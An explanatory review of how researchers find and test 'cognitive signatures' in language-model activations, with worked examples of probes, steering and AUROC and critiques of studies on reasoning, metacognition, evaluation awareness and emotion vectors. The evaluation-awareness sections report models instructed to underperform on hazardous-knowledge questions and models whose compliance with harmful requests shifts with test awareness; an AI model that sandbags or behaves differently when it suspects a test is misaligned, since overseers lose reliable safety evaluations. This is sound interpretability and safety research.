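# Cognitive signatures in language-model activations: what is claimed and how it is measured

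## What counts as a cognitive signature in a model

A large language model produces text one piece at a time, computing many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it does so. A cognitive signature is a pattern in these activations that researchers interpret as a sign of a particular state or way of working. They have proposed signatures for reasoning and recall, confidence and doubt, honesty and deception, and awareness of being tested.

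One example of a cognitive signature is a direction in a model's activations that separates reasoning from recall. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models from four open families on two sorts of question. Some need working out, such as the value of (5+2)*3, while others need only a stored fact, such as the capital of the USA. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each question, averaged them within each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get the direction. Along it, reasoning questions lie mostly on one side and recall questions mostly on the other. A boundary between the two groups can then be used to classify activations as "reasoning" or "recall" before the model begins its answer.

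It is less obvious what we can conclude about the model. The claim that it has entered a reasoning mode, and answers differently because of it, goes much further than the modest claim that a classifier can sort questions, yet papers often rely on the same plot of points for both.

### From text to a point in space

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token starts as a list of numbers from a table the model learned in training, and the list then passes through a stack of layers. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3-14B, an open model that has 40 layers and uses lists of 5,120 numbers.

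Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each part adds something to the list. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, roughly as follows:

- after attention: x′ = x + attention(x)
- after the feed-forward block: new x = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

The running list x is the residual stream. Each block adds its output to x, so the residual stream at any layer equals the starting list plus the outputs of all earlier blocks, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. This makes it a convenient place to record, because the list at one layer carries traces of everything computed for that token so far.

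Attention moves information between tokens. The model computes three shorter lists from each token's list, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the current token's query with the keys of the current and earlier tokens, turns the products into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. This is how the last token's list in "(5+2)*3" can depend on the 5 and the 2. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time, and researchers associate it with transforming features and retrieving facts. Later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones, so a model generating text stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. A new token gets all its information about the earlier text through this cache.

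Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 5,120 numbers fix a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Qwen3-14B produces one such point per token per layer, so a hundred-token prompt yields 4,000 of them. Patterns are too easy to find in a space this large. Sahoo and colleagues used 750 questions, and when there are fewer points than dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always split the points perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. A classifier's accuracy on its training examples is therefore not evidence of a signature, and only its accuracy on examples held back from training counts.

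Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps affect what follows because each written token becomes input for the next. People want measures from activations largely because the written steps can leave out what drives the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer from its activations partway through the chain of thought. A second language model, given only the text so far, judged whether an answer had yet appeared. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge where most questions call for recall, the classifiers could predict the answer well before it appeared in the text. Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer gave similar results, so this was probably not a quirk of the classifier. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level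 science questions, the answer became detectable in the activations and the text at almost the same pace in DeepSeek-R1, though the match was less close in the other large model, GPT-OSS 120B. If text can lag behind activations on a harmless quiz answer, it might also do so for deception, where the stakes are higher.

### Three uses of the word

"Cognitive signature" has no standard definition. Authors use "signature" for at least three kinds of object.

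One kind of signature is a direction in activation space, as in the case of Hong and colleagues, with the state stronger the further a point lies along it. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports six such directions, nearly at right angles to each other, for what it calls metacognitive states, including effort and a sense of evaluation. How well a direction works depends a good deal on how the researcher defines the label. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". Some features do not lie along a line; days of the week, for instance, form a circle in some models. Lee and colleagues conclude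 that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a stated model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset.

Other authors use the term for a set of features, which are the components that a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained for this purpose) breaks an activation into. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) groups such features into "functional parcels", similar to the regions on a brain map, and uses the phrase "internal signatures" for what they provide.

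A signature can also be a shape or a movement. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) treat a chain of thought as a curve through activation space and measure its geometry. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure, the length of the activation vector, to gauge how intensely a model is reasoning. Measuring curves is problematic because a longer text mechanically changes the statistics of its path, whatever the model is doing, as Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*.

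Researchers use the term "signature" in overlapping ways. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) had models list animals and studied the moments when a list jumps from one category to another, such as from sea animals to pets. Their signatures include directions that accompany a jump and a build-up of activity before it. A LessWrong post, *transformers have computational signatures*, defines signatures as "compressed fingerprints of a model's internal dynamics", which combine token statistics, attention patterns, changes in the KV cache and the residual stream. Two papers can therefore both report a signature of reasoning without having measured the same thing, so their agreement or disagreement may mean very little.

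### Accuracy and AUROC

Most of the evidence is reported as one of two measures. One is accuracy, the share of questions classified correctly. Suppose a classifier scores eight questions for "reasoning". The four that need reasoning get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four recall questions get 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If scores above 0.5 count as reasoning, the classifier gets six of eight right, an accuracy of 75%. Guessing would give 50%, because the groups are equal in size. With three equal groups, it would give 33.3%. If 90% of the questions were recall questions, a program that always returned "recall" would be 90% accurate without distinguishing the two kinds of question.

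AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that a random reasoning question gets a higher score than a random recall question. Here, the reasoning question scores higher in fourteen of the sixteen possible pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. The two exceptions are the reasoning questions that score 0.6 and 0.4, when paired with the recall question that scores 0.7. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 regardless of the relative sizes of the two groups.

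AUROC and accuracy can diverge on new data. If all eight scores are halved, their order doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.875. But none of them now exceeds the 0.5 threshold, so every question is classified as recall and accuracy falls to 50%. A high AUROC in a new setting therefore shows that the ranking still holds, but an alarm with a fixed threshold may no longer work.

### Five claims of rising strength

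Applied to the direction that Hong and colleagues found, the claims people make from a signature come to these:

1. Separation: activations differ between reasoning questions and recall questions.
2. Specificity: the difference is due to reasoning, and not to something that tends to come with it, such as numerals.
3. Transfer: the same pattern marks reasoning in kinds of question that played no part in finding it.
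4. Use: the model's answer depends on the pattern.
5. Identity: the pattern amounts to a reasoning mode, as the name suggests.

The claims are ordered by strength, but a study doesn't have to establish them in sequence. For example, it can have decent evidence of use on one dataset and no evidence of transfer.

Showing separation requires a score above chance on held-out examples, and preferably a comparison with a classifier trained on shuffled labels. Hong and colleagues have good evidence of it. They had GPT-4o rate exam questions from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning), and in one version of Llama 3 the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with position along the direction. But the ratings describe the questions rather than how Llama processed them, and a model that has seen a sum in training can recall the answer without working it out.

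A signature is specific to a cognitive process only if rival explanations fail. One simple check is to train a second classifier on the words alone. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) did this for classifiers that track whether files are locked during a computer task. Activations gave an average accuracy of 0.79 and word counts gave 0.77, a gap small enough to be noise. Sahoo and colleagues took deductive, inductive and abductive questions from three different benchmarks, one for each mode, and their classifier separated the modes with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance, once they subtracted whatever the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length could predict. But because each mode came from its own benchmark, subtracting the benchmark's effect was bound to remove the mode's effect too. The study therefore shows that the two can't be separated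 in its data, not that the activations held no trace of reasoning. Hong and colleagues reduced this problem by including multiple-choice and open questions, and more than one language, in both groups. Still, "looks like a calculation" would describe much of their data about as well as "needs reasoning".

A more controlled design keeps the facts fixed and changes only the task. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) paired a recall question, "What is the capital of France?", with a reasoning question that states where Paris and France are and asks which continent Paris is in. The reasoning question is still longer, however, and supplies its own facts.

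Testing whether a pattern transfers requires a different kind of data from the data used to find it. Hong and colleagues report that one direction separates their groups across subjects, formats and languages, which is encouraging to the extent that the plotted datasets were not used to compute the direction. Programming tasks landed near the boundary, which they interpret to mean that programming needs both reasoning and recall. That may be right, but a direction unrelated to programming could also put those tasks in the middle.

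None of this shows that the model uses the direction. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold leftover information that no later step uses, and a classifier will still detect it. To test for use, researchers add the direction while the model runs (steering) or remove it (ablation) and see whether the answers change. When Hong and colleagues steered Llama 3 towards the reasoning side, its accuracy on the exam questions rated as reasoning rose from 24.2% to 33.5%. Gemma 2's rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. Gains on grade-school maths problems were between about one and four points, and Mistral did not improve on the multilingual version. They also steered Llama on 184 questions that it had got wrong and whose position along the direction contradicted their rating. Accuracy rose from 0 to 21%, but since it started at zero, any disturbance that changed answers could only have helped.

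The effect of steering should therefore be compared with that of a random push of the same size. When Sahoo and colleagues did this, steering recovered 40.0% accuracy against 31.7% for random directions, a difference well within chance (p = 0.286). Fartale and colleagues used a similar control. Disabling the components they had tied to recall lowered recall scores by 15 points and reasoning scores by 2, disabling the reasoning components did roughly the reverse, and disabling random components lowered both scores by 2 points. This pattern would be expected if the components were specialized, but with thirty questions per task, a 15-point drop is only four or five questions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) also argues that an intervention shows an effect under the conditions tested, but does not show that the researcher has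 found *the* mechanism.

No single experiment can show that a direction in a model's activations is the cognitive state itself. Showing this first requires a definition of the state that does not mention the classifier. Hong and colleagues define memorisation as failure to cope when a familiar problem changes, and they tested a prediction of this definition on GSM-Symbolic, which reissues school maths problems with new numbers. Suppressing the direction hurt performance more on the altered problems than on the originals, which is the expected result if the direction supports reasoning that generalises. However, I would expect suppressing a direction for careful arithmetic to have the same effect, and ruling that out would take tasks that need reasoning but no arithmetic. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they infer a mental process from a brain scan. *Standards for Belief Representations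 in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria that an internal representation must satisfy before it is useful to call it a belief, and allows that language models may have no representation that meets all four.

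## Finding a state as a direction between contrasting prompts

Hong and colleagues compared reasoning questions with quite different recall questions, so their direction could also reflect other differences between the two groups. Contrast pairs reduce this problem by using two prompts that set the same task and differ only in the state under study. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used sixteen pairs to look for awareness of being tested. In each pair, one prompt says the model is talking to a real user and the other says it is talking to an AI evaluator. Subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's should cancel out the task and leave the difference in state. It will also leave whatever the model computes from the words "AI evaluator", and much of the dispute about these studies is over how to distinguish that from awareness of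 being tested.

### How the method works

The researcher runs both prompts of each pair through the model and records one activation from each, at a chosen layer and token. The usual choice is the last token of the prompt, because it can draw on everything before it and the answer starts from there. Write a⁺ and a⁻ for the two activations from a pair, and n for the number of pairs. The difference of means is then

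v = (1/n) × Σ(a⁺ − a⁻)

Dividing v by its length gives v̂, which points the same way and has length 1. A new prompt with activation h gets the score h · v̂, which is how far h lies along the direction. The score is the sum of the products of the matching entries in h and v̂.

A logistic probe arrives at a direction by training. It has a list of weights w and a constant b, and it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

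as the probability that h came from the first kind of prompt. Training adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for the first kind and near 0 for the second. The weights w then serve as the direction.

Two numbers per activation are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose three pairs give these values:

| Pair | Evaluation prompt | Deployment prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5) | (1, 1) | (2, 4) |
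| 2 | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (5, 6) | (2, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Mean | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |

The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so v̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The evaluation prompts score 5.8, 5.6 and 7.8, and the deployment prompts score 1.4, 0 and 2.8. The group averages are 6.4 and 1.4, so a natural cut-off is their midpoint, 3.9. A held-out prompt at (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, so the probe classifies it as deployment.

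Steering adds a multiple α of this direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv̂

With α = 3, the point (2, 1) moves to (3.8, 3.4) and its score rises to 5.0, which is on the evaluation side. The score always rises by exactly α because v̂ has length 1. The probe's new classification is therefore guaranteed, and only a change in what the model writes counts as evidence.

The difference of means and a logistic probe can give different directions. For example, if two evaluation prompts have activations (9, 2) and (1, 2) and two deployment prompts have (7, 0) and (−1, 0), the difference of means is (2, 2). This direction weights both numbers equally and ranks one deployment prompt above one evaluation prompt, for an AUROC of 0.75. But the second number alone separates the groups perfectly, and a logistic probe will put most of its weight there. Logistic probes are better classifiers for this reason,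 but they can also give little weight to most of what differs between the two conditions if a small part of it is enough to tell them apart.

How much a given α changes an activation depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. Heidari and colleagues multiply v̂ by the average length of the model's activations, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation. Other researchers use a vector of length 1. If a model's activations have 5,120 numbers, each typically about 1 in size, an activation has a length of about 72, and α = 1 then adds a vector about 1.4% as long.

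None of these steps is new. Alain and Bengio described linear probes in 2016, and Turner and colleagues were steering language models with added vectors by 2023. That year, Zou, Phan and colleagues named the approach in *Representation Engineering*, which argued that researchers could isolate and manipulate high-level cognitive variables as directions in activation space. Researchers have since used the method to find directions for refusal, truthfulness and, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, emotions.

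### Six states from six pairs of instructions

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* applies the method to six states. In the paper, Li, Bai and colleagues at the online retailer Shopee propose that models have "functional metacognitive states", or internal variables about the model's own situation, such as how capable it is or how much is at stake. They make no claim about experience. For each state, they built 200 pairs of prompts with the same question but opposite instructions in front of it, then trained a logistic probe at every layer on the last token of the prompt. The table paraphrases the instructions and gives the best layer's accuracy in three Qwen3 models, where guessing would give 0.50.

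| State | One instruction | The opposite | 0.6B | 14B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The answer will get a score | A friend is asking casually | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Self-assessed capability | You are an expert in mathematics | You are a small, error-prone model | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Perceived risk | Mistakes will have consequences | This is only practice | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
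| Computational effort | Answer at once, with no explanation | Take time and show the reasoning | 0.68 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Audience expertise | Explain it to a PhD researcher | Explain it to a five-year-old | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Intentionality | Give only a precise answer | Explore the topic creatively | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The prompts for the first four states use school maths problems, and those for the last two use exam questions from many subjects. Average accuracy rises from 0.63 in the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.85 at 14 billion and 1.00 at 30 billion. It is also 1.00 in a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only 0.74 in Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion. Li and colleagues conclude that these states become easier to read as models grow, and that design and training matter as well as size.

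The rise in accuracy from 0.6B to 30B is too large to be noise, but the figures for the smallest and largest models are weak evidence. Holding out one fifth of 400 prompts leaves 80 for testing. If a probe guessed at random in each of the smallest model's 28 layers, the best layer would score about 0.61 on 80 prompts, so an average of 0.63 is barely above chance. This model's published layer-by-layer figures are also identical for evaluation awareness and audience expertise at all ten layers shown, which is probably a copying error. For the 235B model and Llama 4, every accuracy listed is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests a test set of only seven prompts. A probe that was right 65% of the time would get all seven right in one attempt in twenty. Llama 4's "below-chance" 0.43 for audience expertise would be three right out of seven.

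### Reading the state or reading the instruction

Perfect accuracy is less impressive because the prompts state the condition in words, and the wording is fixed for each state. A text search for "immediately" would sort the effort prompts without any access to the model. The model must process these words, so its activations will inevitably differ. Researchers still need to show that the model has turned the instruction into a state that then shapes how it works.

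In the 30B model, the effort probe is already perfect at layer 0, the output of the first block, where evaluation awareness scores 0.99 and perceived risk 0.95. At that point, the last token has gathered information from earlier tokens only once, so it holds little more than a blend of the words in the prompt. It would be surprising if the model's level of effort were already determined. Li and colleagues interpret these results as early encoding of "low-level" metacognitive states, but the presence of the words is a simpler explanation.

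Audience expertise and intentionality are more likely to be states the model works out, since audience expertise starts at 0.64 and reaches about 1.00 by layer 31, and intentionality starts at 0.81 and reaches about 1.00 by layer 22. But these are also the two states that Li and colleagues tested on exam questions, which have long lists of answer options. The instruction comes before the question, so the options put more text between it and the last token, and that distance might explain the slower climb. Running all six instructions on both kinds of question would show whether it does.

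Li and colleagues consider a rival explanation, the "adapter hypothesis", that the probes might rely on shortcuts tied to the training questions. To test this, they applied the probes without retraining to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and accuracy averaged 81%. They argue that a probe that only detected maths formatting, for example, could not tell formal from casual framing on trivia.

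That is right about maths formatting. But the SimpleQA prompts change only the questions, which never determined the label. They keep the training prompts' instructions, so a detector of those instructions would pass the test as easily as a detector of states.

The result also varies across models and datasets. The 81% covers the three smaller Qwen models, and it falls to 79% with the 235B model and 74% with Llama 4. The scores for these two larger models are all multiples of a quarter, as a test on four prompts would give. In the 30B model, the perceived-risk probe fell from 100% on maths problems to 50% on SimpleQA, although the sentences about risk had not changed, so it does not reliably detect even the instruction it was built from. A shift in the scores relative to the cut-off could explain the drop, and an AUROC would have shown whether the probe still ranked the prompts correctly.

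In the 14B model, by contrast, accuracy was higher on the new questions (94%) than on the original ones (85%). Li and colleagues treat this as evidence against the adapter hypothesis. The result is also consistent with a detector of instructions, because SimpleQA questions are short, which puts the instruction closer to the last token.

A stronger test would hold out wordings as well as questions. Researchers could train the probe on some ways of saying that a task is risky and test it on others, or on prompts that don't state the risk. For example, a nurse's question about the dose for a patient now on the ward has high stakes even if the nurse doesn't say so. If a probe trained on explicit warnings distinguished that question from a similar one in a pharmacology quiz, it would be hard to attribute its success to a repeated sentence.

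### Why right angles prove little

Li and colleagues find that their six directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and they take this as confirmation that the states are structurally independent. They measure the angles by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the 14B model, the cosines between different states average about 0.06 in absolute value, and the largest is 0.25.

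In a space with many dimensions, however, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.014 for this model's 5,120 dimensions. The probes for evaluation awareness and intentionality have a cosine of 0.25, so they are much closer together than two random directions would typically be. Even useless probes can pass this test of independence. In the 0.6B model, every cosine between probes is below 0.08, though some of the probes are no better than guessing.

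The directions also come from different layers, because each comes from the layer where its probe did best. A model can encode the same information differently in different layers, so two probes for the same state might have a low cosine if they came from different layers. In the 14B model, most of the probes come from layers 4 to 6, but the audience-expertise probe comes from layer 18. Its cosines with the other five are all 0.02 or less, the lowest of any state. The published comparison for the 30B model covers only three of the six states.

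Another analysis in the study suggests that the six states overlap. When Li and colleagues took the plain differences of means for the states, a single component accounted for 68–97% of the variation among them, depending on the model. They interpret this component as a shared signal that "the prompt has been modified", from which the logistic probes extract separate directions. But both prompts in every pair carry an added instruction, so subtracting one from the other should remove that signal. The component seems more likely to come from tone, because being scored, being an expert, facing serious consequences and addressing a researcher are all formal situations, while their opposites are mostly casual. Logistic probes could ignore this shared difference in tone and separate each pair by its particular wording, as in the example with (9, 2) and (1, 2). The right angles between the probes'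 directions would then reflect the different words used for each state.

### Sixteen questions per push

Steering could support the interpretation, since leftover traces of an instruction should not change how well a model solves problems. Li and colleagues added or subtracted a vector of length 1 at each probe's best layer while the model answered maths problems. They scored the answers for accuracy and stylistic features, using a separate formula for each state. In the formula for evaluation awareness, for example, headings and mathematical typesetting raise the score and contractions lower it.

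The paper's most striking result is for self-assessed capability in the 14B model, where accuracy rises from 25% when the model is steered towards low capability to 44% when it is steered towards high capability. Without steering, accuracy is 38%. The test had sixteen questions, so these scores correspond to four, seven and six correct answers. Steering towards high capability therefore gained one correct answer compared with no steering, and in the 30B model it lost one.

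Even 38% is oddly low for a model of this size on school maths. Li and colleagues mention that an earlier run of the 30B model gave misleading results because it cut answers off at 256 tokens, so they repeated it with a limit of 4,096. The 14B model's answers average about 150 words, which would be consistent with the shorter limit. If the 14B run used that limit, its accuracy would partly measure whether the model finished its answers within 256 tokens.

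The effort direction has a larger effect. Steering the 30B model towards brevity cut its answers from 686 words to 491 on average, or 28%, while correct answers went from thirteen to fourteen out of sixteen. Steering the other way barely changed the length. A few very long answers can skew an average over sixteen, and in the much larger test on the 0.6B model, with 200 questions, the drop was only two words, from 285 to 283. In the 14B model the style score moved in the wrong direction. The effect at 30B may well be real, but confirming it would take more questions and a random push of the same size for comparison.

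Prompting and steering for evaluation awareness have opposite effects on style in the 30B model. Telling the model that its answer will be scored makes the answer more formal, raising the style score by 0.64. Steering along the evaluation direction makes it less formal, with a difference of −0.18 between the two ends of the steering range. Li and colleagues call this a polarity mismatch between the direction and the style measure. But if the instruction worked through this direction, the prompt and steering should shift the score the same way.

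Audience expertise showed the opposite of the hoped-for pattern, with near-perfect probes and almost no effect from steering. The models plainly do adapt to their audience, although Li and colleagues suggest that the model encodes this state without acting on it. Asked about a Martian meteorite, the 235B model mentioned "polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons" to the researcher and described a space rock like a cookie to the child. Information about the audience must therefore reach the output, but evidently not mainly through the probe's direction. Steering did have a larger effect on the 235B model, moving its audience score by 0.50, but the wrong way.

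As further evidence of independence, Li and colleagues added all six directions at once while the models answered SimpleQA questions. Five of the six style scores rose as predicted in the 30B model, and four of six did in the 235B model. Coin flips would match the prediction for five or more of six scores about 11% of the time. In the other three models, one, three and three scores rose as predicted, bringing the total to sixteen out of thirty, roughly what chance would give. The scores are also not independent, since several of them share ingredients such as headings and length, so a single change in formatting can move two or three together.

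The sample answers shorten far more than the average answer does. In one, the unsteered 30B model uses 739 words to consider when the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin won a programming-languages award, while the steered model answers confidently in 53 words that it was 2001, when the correct year is 2010. A second example shrinks from 757 words to 48. Across all sixteen questions, the average length fell only from 669 words to 636. Because these two answers lost nearly 1,400 words between them, the other fourteen must have grown by about 60 words on average.

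### Probes for awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness has attracted more of this work than any other state, because safety tests would be misleading if models behaved well only when they recognised a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied it in Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Their preferred contrast set has 203 questions that ask the model whether it is being evaluated. Each question has two versions that differ only in the answer letter at the end, which means "yes" in one and "no" in the other, and they take the activations from that letter. Both versions therefore contain the same instructions, but the method relies on the model treating an answer someone else wrote as its own.

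The resulting direction separated test prompts from ordinary requests in another dataset with an AUROC of 0.816, against 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length. A direction built from general true-or-false questions did almost as well, at 0.795. Those questions have nothing to do with evaluation, so the dataset's two classes must differ in ways that unrelated directions can detect. Noël (2026) found in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that word counts alone separate those classes almost perfectly.

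Nguyen and colleagues then applied their probe to four sets of deception tests, and it classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each set as test-like. They take this as a sign that models represent current safety tests as artificial. That may be so, but steering with the probe directions had little effect. When they told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

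Chaudhary, Su and colleagues extended the method to fifteen models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025). For each model they took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5. This distance tended to grow with model size, and they describe the trend as a power law that could help forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. They left the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, out of the main analysis. They cite anomalous patterns, which they link to reports that these models had seen benchmark questions in training.

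Noël offers another explanation for such exceptions. He wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and combined them into 36 contrasts around identical task text. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording, with 21 contrasts giving a positive trend and 15 a negative one. A researcher who used only one contrast could have reported either trend in good faith. The trend that Chaudhary and colleagues found rests on a single contrast set. Noël could correct it only for the choice of the best layer, and the trend remained after that correction, falling only from 0.60 to 0.56.

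The directions also depend on the wording. Two directions that Noël built from the same contrast, using different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different contrasts had a cosine of 0.37. That is still well above what random directions would give, so the contrasts share something, possibly awareness of evaluation. But the shared part accounts for only 27% of the variation, and nearly all the rest is specific to one wording or the other. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine contrasts, even if the models differ as much as published scores imply. Li and colleagues used 200 questions per state with fixed instructions, which makes the result precise for one wording, but adding questions can't remove the dependence on wording.

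Varying the format of the training prompts also helps. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that a standard probe classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as evaluations when they were rewritten in exam format. Training the probe on both formats reduced that share to 7.2%.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, labelled activations by what the model wrote instead of by which prompt it received. They gave three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models harmful requests in two versions, one with plausible names and web addresses and the other with obviously fake ones. Another language model then searched the written reasoning for passages suggesting that the request might be a test, such as a remark that the user might be checking whether the model would refuse. Probes trained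 on each passage's average activation distinguished these passages from other reasoning with 93–95% accuracy.

These labels are closer to the state of interest, since the model brought up the test itself. But the probe uses activations from tokens that already express the suspicion, so it may detect talk about testing. For one of the models, Abdelnabi and Salem also tried the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, and accuracy fell from 95% to about 71%. The lower figure is more relevant to detecting awareness that a model does not mention.

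It is unclear whether directions from contrast pairs track this unspoken awareness. Heidari and colleagues found that their directions separated benchmark questions from real users' requests in six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. They also checked whether prompts that scored as more evaluation-like led the models to write about being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than for random directions. However, the models mentioned testing in at most 6% of responses, so there were few mentions for any score to correlate with.

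Steering had clearer effects. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised a judge's rating of how openly the model showed awareness, on a scale from 0 to 3, by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The pushes were as large as the full length of the activation, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing. A direction built from the words "AI evaluator" might also make a model mention evaluators by making such words more likely, without changing how the model represents its situation.

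A model's actions are less likely than its wording to be affected by an accident of vocabulary, and Abdelnabi and Salem have the more useful data on actions. They steered models by editing their weights along the probe direction, then counted how often the models carried out harmful requests involving real institutions, such as forging a university transcript. QwQ-32B complied 36% of the time before the edit, 56% after an edit towards awareness and 29% after one away from it. We would expect this pattern if believing that a request is only a test makes the model more willing to comply. In Qwen3-32B, compliance rose from 20% after both edits, to 22% with more awareness and 42% with less. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that suspicion of a test may have been holding Qwen3 back. Alternatively, the edit might have damaged the model's tendency to refuse, which testing a random edit of the same size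 could reveal.

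## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most extensively tested directions are for emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for 171 of them in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model built by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They had some reason to expect these directions, since models learn to predict text that people wrote, and representing the writer's emotion helps with that. An angry customer, for example, writes differently from a satisfied one. Developers then train the model to play an assistant, and it may use the same representations in that role.

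### From stories to vectors

Claude wrote the training text itself. For each of 171 emotion words, it wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, or 205,200 stories in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and physical sensations. Searching for the word "desperate" would therefore do little to identify the desperate stories, which makes this text a clear improvement on the fixed instructions that Li and colleagues used.

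The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If m(e) is the average over all stories about emotion e, the vector for that emotion is

v(e) = m(e) − (1/171) × Σ m

where the sum runs over all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories share, such as being short fiction by Claude.

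To remove influences other than emotion, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions along which these varied most. They took enough of these directions to explain half the variance and removed each emotion vector's component along them. For example, if activations on neutral text were pairs of numbers that varied mainly in the first number, the emotion vector (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The main findings also hold without this step.

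### What the vectors respond to

Sofroniew and colleagues searched a large collection of unrelated documents for the passages that scored highest on each vector, and found that they generally illustrated the right emotion. They also wrote twelve user messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user has been unemployed for 18 months, has no savings and has just received an eviction notice. They measured the scores at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, and the vectors largely matched the intended emotions. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, perhaps because the model was preparing a kind response.

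A more demanding test changes only a number. A user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rises to dangerous levels, the "afraid" score rises and the "calm" score falls. In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. Early layers show no systematic difference between the two doses, but in late layers the "terrified" score is higher for the larger one. The user's cheerful wording is the same in both cases, so the score must depend on what the dose means. This is good evidence against simple word matching, but a vector for danger would behave the same way as a vector for fear.

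To check whether the vectors also encoded the plots of the stories, the researchers steered the model with the vectors and asked, "What just happened?" The model replied that the conversation had only just started, occasionally in a tone that suited the emotion, and did not recount events from the stories.

### Preferences between activities

The first test of whether the model uses these vectors looked at its stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, asked the model to choose between every pair in both orders (4,032 questions), and turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 212 points above another should win about 77% of the time. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

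They then measured how active each vector was while the model read each activity. Activity of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activity of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Part of these correlations comes from the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. In the published table of scores, the correlation for "blissful" falls to about 0.50 without the 16 activities labelled unsafe or misaligned. There are also odd cases, such as "work on something you find genuinely boring", which activates the "blissful" vector twice as strongly as being trusted with something important.

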